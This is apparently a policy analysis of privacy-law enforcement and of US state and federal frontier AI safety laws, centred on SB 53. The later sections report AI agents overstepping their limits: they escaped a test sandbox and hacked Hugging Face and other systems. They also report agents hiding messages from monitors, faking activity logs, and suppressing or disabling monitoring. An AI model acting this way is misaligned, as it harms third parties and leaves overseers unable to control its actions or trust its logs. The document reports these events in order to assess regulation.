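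Other states followed at different speeds. Texas sued the insurer Allstate in January 2025, six months after its privacy law took effect, alleging that it had secretly collected driving data through people's phones. Connecticut announced its first settlement in July 2025, two years after its law took effect. In that settlement, the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork paid $85,000 after failing to fix its privacy notice.

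California's penalties are small by European standards. The law originally allowed up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved children. Both amounts now rise with inflation. Through the end of 2025, the attorney general's settlements ranged from $375,000 with the delivery company DoorDash to $1.55 million with the health website Healthline.

### California's privacy agency

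California is the only state with an agency devoted to privacy. Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020, and it gained the power to enforce the privacy act in July 2023. Its early cases were mostly against data brokers that had not registered with the state. These violations are easy to prove because an official only has to compare a list of companies with the register.

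In the agency's first larger case, in March 2025, Honda agreed to pay $632,500 for violations that included making it too hard for people to opt out. Of that sum, $382,500 was for the treatment of 153 consumers, at $2,500 each, which means the agency counted each affected person as a separate violation. In September 2025, the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million after an investigation that began with one complaint from a customer in Placerville.

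These sums are about the same size as the attorney general's, and the agency wasn't much faster, taking 20 months to bring its first large case. Its advantage is that its staff can't be reassigned to opioid or antitrust cases. It found Honda's violations while reviewing how carmakers handle data, whereas New York City's consumer department relied mainly on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software. A specialized agency can also bring minor cases that an attorney general would probably skip.

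### Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas come closer than any other pair of states to an experiment on the effect of private lawsuits. Within about a year of each other, they passed similar laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Both laws require companies to inform people and get their consent before collecting the data. Illinois let people sue companies that mishandled their data, while Texas left enforcement to its attorney general.

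| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 2008 | Usually dated to 2009 |
| Who can sue | People whose data a company mishandled | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000, or $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Up to $25,000 |
| First cases | 2015 | 2022 |
| First settlement | 2016: $1.5 million from a tanning salon chain | 2024: $1.4 billion from Meta |
| Number of cases | More than 1,000 | Two large cases, against Meta and Google |
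| Meta | $650 million | $1.4 billion |
| Google | $100 million | $1.375 billion, including two other privacy cases |

The two cases against Meta concerned the same conduct. From about 2010, Facebook scanned the faces in users' photos and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015 and won a $650 million settlement, which a judge approved in 2021. Texas sued in February 2022 and settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years.

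Private lawyers in Illinois acted about seven years earlier than the Texas attorney general. They took the greater risk, because it was unclear in 2015 whether the Illinois law covered scans of photographs. By the time Texas sued, Meta had already paid in Illinois and announced that it would shut down the feature. The Texas case took less than two and a half years, perhaps partly because of the Illinois case.

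Once Texas acted, it recovered at least as much money as private suits had in Illinois. Meta paid about $45 per resident in Texas and $51 per resident in Illinois. Google paid far more in Texas, but its $1.375 billion settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so the share for biometric data can't be determined. A public enforcer with a high maximum penalty can match what private suits recover from the largest companies.

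Private suits in Illinois reached many more companies than the attorney general's suits in Texas. Most of the Illinois cases were against employers that used fingerprint scanners to record working hours, and no Texas attorney general is known to have sued over such a scanner. The comparison is imperfect because the Illinois law has stricter rules on written consent and the two states have different courts and politics, but those differences can hardly explain the gap between more than 1,000 cases in Illinois and two in Texas.

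### Did the Illinois suits go too far?

The number of suits grew quickly after *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), in which the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. Without that ruling, most of the suits over time clocks would probably have failed, because the workers could rarely prove a loss.

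Potential damages soon reached billions of dollars. In the first case to reach a jury, in 2022, the railroad BNSF lost to 45,600 truck drivers whose fingerprints it had scanned at its rail yards. The judge awarded $5,000 for each driver, a total of $228 million, but later threw out the award, and BNSF settled for $75 million. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The restaurant chain estimated that it could owe its 9,500 workers more than $17 billion.

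Illinois changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. Under that rule, White Castle would owe at most $5,000 per worker, or $47.5 million in total, and at most $9.5 million if it had only been negligent. The legislature kept the private right to sue, which suggests that the bigger problem had been how courts counted violations.

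Critics also complained that the suits mainly enriched lawyers. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, while users who filed a claim got about $400 each. The lawyers' share was 15% of the settlement, which is low for a class action, and $400 is a lot for someone who had lost no money. The complaint is more persuasive for small employers that settled because they couldn't afford to risk a trial. But public enforcement may not compensate the people affected at all. Texas's settlement with Meta paid nothing directly to the people whose faces the company had scanned, and private lawyers were still involved because Texas hired outside firms to help with the case.

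The law also affected what companies sold. Sony, for example, did not sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois because it recognizes its owners' faces. Supporters could call that a success for privacy, while critics could object that people who wanted the dog would have consented to the face recognition and lost the chance to buy it.

Private suits won concessions even from Clearview. The company settled one Illinois case in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database of faces to most private companies nationwide. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a second settlement, which gave the people suing a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, because it didn't have enough cash to pay them. European regulators had announced larger fines, but Clearview's assets and most of its customers are in the United States.

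### How long the first penalty takes

The table gives the first prominent fine or settlement under each of five privacy laws. Regulators had issued a few small GDPR fines before the one listed.

| Law | Enacted | In force | First prominent fine or settlement | Years since enactment | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | April 2016 | May 2018 | Google, January 2019: €50 million (France) | 2.7 | 0.7 |
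| Connecticut privacy act | May 2022 | July 2023 | TicketNetwork, July 2025: $85,000 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| California privacy act | June 2018 | January 2020 | Sephora, August 2022: $1.2 million | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Illinois biometric law | October 2008 | October 2008 | L.A. Tan, December 2016: $1.5 million | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Texas biometric law | 2009 | 2009 | Meta, July 2024: $1.4 billion | About 15 | About 15 |

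The biometric laws took longest to be enforced partly because they came early, and few companies were scanning faces in 2008. AI laws are unlikely to be delayed for the same reason, since most of them regulate products that millions of people already use.

By this standard, the lack of cases under most AI laws is normal. California's AB 2013, on training data, took effect in January 2026. If its first penalty took as long as the first one under the state's privacy act, it would come in August 2028. The record of New York City's law on hiring software looks poor even for a new kind of law, because it has been in force for 41 months, ten months longer than California's privacy act had been when Sephora settled.

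One explanation for the GDPR's short lag is that Europe already had privacy regulators with staff and experience, who had enforced an older law since the 1990s. AI legislators could copy that arrangement, but the EU's AI Act and most American AI laws have no such predecessor. Privacy was a new subject for California's attorney general, and the state's privacy act took almost two years longer to produce the Sephora settlement than the GDPR took to produce the French fine on Google.

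### Which lessons apply to AI

California's privacy agency shows that a dedicated agency helps with finding violations and bringing small cases. Ireland also has a dedicated regulator, but it has collected almost nothing from the companies that matter most, because an appeal automatically stops payment. Legislators who want AI fines to deter large companies could require them to deposit the money during an appeal or charge them interest if they lose. Either change would probably deter them more than a higher maximum fine.

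Private suits worked in Illinois because the law set a fixed sum per person and courts didn't require proof of harm. A chatbot law that lets people sue only over an actual injury, as California's does, will probably avoid the excesses of Illinois, but companies will have less to fear from breaking it when the harm is hard to trace.

Privacy regulators also get a steady supply of leads. Companies must report most data breaches to them, and DLA Piper counted an average of 443 reports a day across Europe in the latest year. Officials can detect many other violations from outside the company, and the EDPB offers them free software that checks whether a website they visit complies with the law. They can't check from outside whether an AI developer tested a model for dangerous abilities before using it internally.

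The biggest difference is who gets hurt. A company that scans faces without consent wrongs people whom a court can identify and count, and every large sum in the Illinois cases came from multiplying a fixed amount by their number. A developer that skips a safety test may wrong nobody in particular until there is a disaster, and then there may be too many victims for it to compensate. Penalties for such breaches have to apply before anyone is injured, and privacy law has few penalties like that beyond fines for failing to register or report.

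## How have the laws on frontier AI developers worked so far?

Three states have passed laws meant to make developers of the most capable AI models manage the risk of a disaster. Only California's SB 53 is in force, and no penalty under it is publicly known after 11 months. After OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026, California's emergency office concluded that the law did not require a report. The attorney general sued over the attack in November, but the front page of his complaint cites only older laws.

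### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

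Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

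A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The confidential summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

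SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 co-writers, describes this as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which examines all three states' laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company can be fined for breaking the promises it writes, which gives it a reason to promise little.

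New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment she signed in March 2026 brought it close to the California law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law to use the same template. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also center on safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

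The table compares the three laws. Some details for Illinois come from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as passed by the state Senate, and the signed law may differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; some duties January 2028 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
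| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | Largely the same | Largely the same, plus audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |
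| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Whistleblowers | Safety staff can sue over retaliation | No provision of its own | Protections and confidential reporting channels |

The Illinois penalties and the attorney general's exclusive role come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

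The Illinois and California reporting deadlines differ in starting point as well as length. Illinois counts from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. If a company found alarming activity logs on March 1 and confirmed a week later that a model had caused serious harm, it might have to report by March 4 in Illinois but could argue that it had until March 23 in California. Both states require a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

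Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate's version bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what it publishes, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. An auditor who wants to test an unreleased model might have to argue that the model counts as "materials." The audit assesses whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework, even if that framework is weak.

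### SB 53's penalty and its protection for whistleblowers

An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but legislators cut the maximum to $1 million before the bill passed in September 2025. If a developer that violates the law has a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, the cut lowered its expected penalty from $1 million to $100,000. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that the law classifies as large.

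A large developer faces the penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework

A false statement doesn't count if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 sets no penalty for those that don't. The attorney general could probably sue them under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53's enforcement section also provides for a fine but doesn't mention an injunction, so a court could fine a developer $1 million for ignoring its framework without ordering the developer to follow it.

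Individuals can't sue over most violations, but SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal officials or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If a fired safety researcher shows that her report to the attorney general probably contributed to the decision, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask a judge for an injunction early in the case, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

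These protections could matter more than the fine, because staff are among the few people who can see whether a company follows its framework. An engineer who notices a breach but works on a team the protections don't cover has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The Midas Project's first complaint

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching its duty to follow its own framework. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework called for extra safeguards at that rating against the model deceiving people or escaping oversight, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

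OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

If the attorney general had sued, a court would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework isn't a contract, and SB 53 has no rule for resolving ambiguities in one. Courts must interpret the act itself liberally to achieve its purposes, which might help the state. Without a rule for unclear frameworks, companies benefit from vague wording, because it's harder to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

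SB 53 also lets a large developer change its framework, even to weaken or drop a promise, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute index which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as models approached certain danger levels.

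### Why the July attack fell below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident," which it defines as any of four events:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and this "results in death or bodily injury."
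2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is hurt as a result.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

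OpenAI lost control of its models, but the third item applies only if someone is killed or hurt, and nobody was. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

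The first three items require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur, so only the fourth could cover the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each of the fourth item's conditions in a LawAI commentary, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They were unsure whether the models had used deception. The models might have just tried everything that could help them complete their task, and in July the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide this. Later evidence makes deception more likely. In late August, after the emergency office had given its view at the hearing, METR published an outside report. It found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

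The condition about evaluations probably doesn't prevent reporting. SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also thought the attack arguably met this condition.

They considered the last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk," the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state could answer that the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct. But no court has said how much extra risk is "material," so a developer deciding whether to report can choose the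 reading that suits it.

Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would not have had to reveal much. On the emergency office's form, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The public wouldn't have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach and probably sooner than the 15-day deadline would have required.

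The high threshold matters more when companies don't announce an incident. Mission Local cites Reuters reporting that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover that case either, or the ones that Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer. To learn of such cases, the state depends on a company volunteering the information or a victim tracing the attack.

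The confidential summaries of internal risks might have given the state some warning, but a developer has to summarize only "any assessment" it makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less thoroughly, or not at all, when a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one.

Legislators don't know how well the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The public can read developers' published frameworks but not their internal risk summaries. The first official figures are due from January 2027, when the emergency office must start reporting annually on critical safety incidents and the attorney general on whistleblower reports. If the emergency office reports no incidents,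 the reason could be that few events meet the definition.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company had opposed the state's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, and didn't support SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI proposed that developers monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

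This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it might not cover a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching another company's systems. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as surprising evidence of dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. To keep the burden manageable, they suggest letting companies send a simple notice first and the details later, and letting an agency adjust the list of reportable events.

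Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed OpenAI's specific request but found its claim of support for SB 53 "a little funny" given how the company had behaved at the time. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, so it helps to hear it from OpenAI. The Next Web also reported a more cynical reading, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

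State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the attack would have been reportable under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would also have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, and in September he told Mission Local that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong. He was running for Congress and has an interest in defending his first bill, but a former OpenAI employee also told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An audit might have found the weak test environment in time, but only if it had covered unreleased models.

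Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment to the reporting threshold is publicly known. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the changes California needs to make.

### California's suit against OpenAI

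The Midas Project made a second complaint in September 2026. That month the attorney general's office announced an investigation of OpenAI, and it served the subpoena on September 30. The office sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also describes only unfair competition and nuisance claims. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law allows suits over violations of other laws. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and both alleged acts resemble breaches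 of SB 53.

Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident, and it can ask for more than a fine. It is seeking orders to end the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. SB 53 allows this because, under its text, its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit other remedies.

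But fines under the Unfair Competition Law may be smaller. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court found 80 violations by each, the fines would total at most $400,000, while 80 violations of SB 53 by one large developer could cost up to $80 million. The state could close that gap by persuading the court to count each misled user as a violation. A court order limiting how OpenAI tests new models would probably matter more to the company than any of these fines.

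A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or many people share. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company doesn't qualify. But the complaint describes a wider danger to anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorized access to databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information.

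OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reported. The total doesn't show how serious they were, since an agent that briefly reached the internet might count the same as one that broke into a hospital's records. Still, the figure came out through an investigation, after SB 53's reporting system had been running for most of a year.

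The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the allegation that the company withheld details about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. SB 53 gives the attorney general no special power to inspect a developer, so the office depends on subpoenas, which a judge may have to enforce. The lawsuit gives it another way to demand records.

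One of the state's other examples may be a better test of SB 53 than the July attack. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents used deception to do this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply, but the state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

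OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a way to identify when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

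The first point, about whom the state chose to sue, has some force, since Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents and California isn't known to have sued either. But it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's tests were unsafe. The independent report is also a limited defense. Mission Local reported that the outside researchers could examine only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards or its response had worked. The report therefore can't settle one of the state's main allegations, that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

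### New York's new office and register

New York plans to supervise large frontier developers more closely than California does when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The amended act creates an office to oversee them within the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. These developers must register by filing a disclosure statement, and they must help fund the office. The office can write rules, and the attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

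Illinois may have a similar system. Under the Senate's version of SB 315, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee.

Registration gives officials a list of the companies they supervise, which New York City never had for employers that use hiring software. A list is less useful for frontier developers, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and most of them are well known. Making developers pay for the office may help more, because the office is then less likely to run short of staff when the state budget is tight, and its employees can specialize in AI.

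But specialists can act only on the incidents they learn about. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way, and an agency normally can't change a definition in a statute. If a model carried out the same kind of attack in 2027, its developer could tell New York that it had nothing to report, as California's emergency office concluded in 2026.

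## What would make a frontier safety law enforceable?

Suppose a frontier developer has just over $500 million in annual revenue, making it about the smallest that California's SB 53 treats as large. Its safety framework requires a month of tests before releasing a new model. The model will bring in $10 million a month, half of it profit, so skipping the tests and releasing a month early would add $5 million in profit.

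SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a fine of 3% of turnover, the percentage the EU uses for general-purpose models, would be $15 million. The table multiplies each maximum by a 10% and a 50% chance of being penalized. It also includes a developer with $50 billion in revenue, assuming its gain grows in proportion to revenue.

| | $500 million in revenue | $50 billion in revenue |
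|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a month early | $5 million | $500 million |
| $1 million fine, 10% chance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 million fine, 50% chance | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3% fine, 10% chance | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| 3% fine, 50% chance | $7.5 million | $750 million |

The $1 million fine wouldn't deter either company even if it was certain to pay. The smaller company earns that much from the new model in six days, and the larger one in about an hour and a half. The 3% fine grows with the company, but it deters only if the chance of paying it is more than one in three. To find the smallest fine that would deter, divide the gain by the chance:

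minimum fine = gain from the violation ÷ probability of being penalized

At a 10% chance, the fine would have to be 10% of revenue, which is $50 million for the smaller company and $5 billion for the larger one.

Counting violations separately could deter only the smaller company. If a court treated each of the 30 days of early release as a violation, the maximum fine under SB 53 would be $30 million. The smaller company would then have a reason to comply if it expected a more than one-in-six chance of paying that amount. The larger one would still be $470 million ahead after paying in full. Fixed fines that accumulate can ruin a small developer while barely affecting a large one. A year of daily violations would cost up to $365 million, which is 73% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.7% of the larger one's.

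The size of the gain is a guess. A month's lead over a rival could be worth far more than a month's profit, or much less if customers would have bought the model later anyway.

Several bills in Congress would change these sums, but none has become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious ones as of early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

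### Larger fines

Supporters of revenue-based fines argue that a company shouldn't be able to treat a penalty as a minor business expense. The example supports their argument, since a fine capped at $1 million is too small to deter a company of either size.

But larger fines would also give companies more reason to promise little in the frameworks they write for themselves under SB 53.

Advocates of tougher laws reply that the government should write the standards. In a September 2026 letter, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies." Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, posted the letter on its website (ARI, 2026).

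Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, companies would write their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for those frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company then couldn't escape a large fine by promising nothing, though a vague minimum would still leave it wide discretion over what to promise.

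### Power to block a model

Blocking a release takes away the profit a company would have made from it. If officials delayed the new model for three months, the larger company in the example would lose $1.5 billion in profit and the smaller one $15 million. Each loss equals the company's 3% fine, and officials would not have to count violations.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls for "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. With this authority, officials might block a safe model by mistake or to punish a company they dislike.

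The July FRONTIER Act has protections against this. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary of Commerce can renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

These limits seem reasonable, but the threshold for acting may be too high. The Secretary must find a present or impending risk of a disaster about as large as the ones SB 53 covers. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was far less severe, so to act, the Secretary would have had to show that the models were about to do something much worse.

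Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a similar threshold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company calls its proposals "sensible policies." Hashim objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Some of this criticism also applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which lets federal officials restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders.

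A company that ignored one of those orders could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The larger company in the example would earn almost $17 million a day from its new model, so it would still make money by defying the government if a court counted one violation a day. Willful violations are also a crime, and the threat of prosecution would probably deter the company's managers more than the fine.

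A licensing rule, as in the MONITOR Act, keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, whereas emergency orders leave it on sale until an official acts. Violations are easy to spot because anyone can see that a company has released an unlicensed model. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a rule has force only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. An overworked agency would either delay safe models or approve ones it had barely examined.

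Release controls also don't cover models that companies use only internally. The SAFE draft would have the government test models before internal use too, and the July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model during development. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the testing has to be secure.

### Mandatory independent audits

Audits affect the other part of the formula, the chance of being penalized. If they raised it from 10% to 50% in the example, the smaller company's expected cost from a 3% fine would rise from $1.5 million to $7.5 million, and skipping the tests would no longer save it money. The letter to Senate leaders argues that audits must be mandatory because companies otherwise decide how much to disclose. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favors placing "truly independent monitors" inside companies.

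The July FRONTIER Act requires large developers to have an annual audit of their compliance with the law. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time. It judges whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh that risk, which is much harder than judging whether the company kept its promises. If the verifier concludes that a disaster is imminent, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

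Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organization that supports this approach. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that the government should rely on a competitive market of verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results.

But competition doesn't remove a company-paid auditor's incentive to be lenient. Anthropic's draft wouldn't either, because it lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The July FRONTIER Act directs the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Those reports might expose a lack of independence, but only after lenient verifiers had approved some models.

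The Institute for Security and Technology says that with only about five frontier labs, the government could instead do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. The SAFE draft does this by placing government evaluators inside the companies. For so few companies, government assessment is probably the better choice if the government can hire enough experts; otherwise, private verifiers make more sense.

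Some developers may face audits before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues say the White House's SI Force has given them until the end of December to bring in outside auditors, but the paper doesn't mention a penalty for missing the deadline.

### Liability for harm

The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could presumably seek compensation without waiting for an attorney general to sue.

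Liability is attractive because regulators don't have to foresee every danger. Developers know the most about their models, and having to pay for the harm gives them a reason to find the right precautions themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give other duties consequences, but adds that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

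However, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A developer with $1 billion in assets can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

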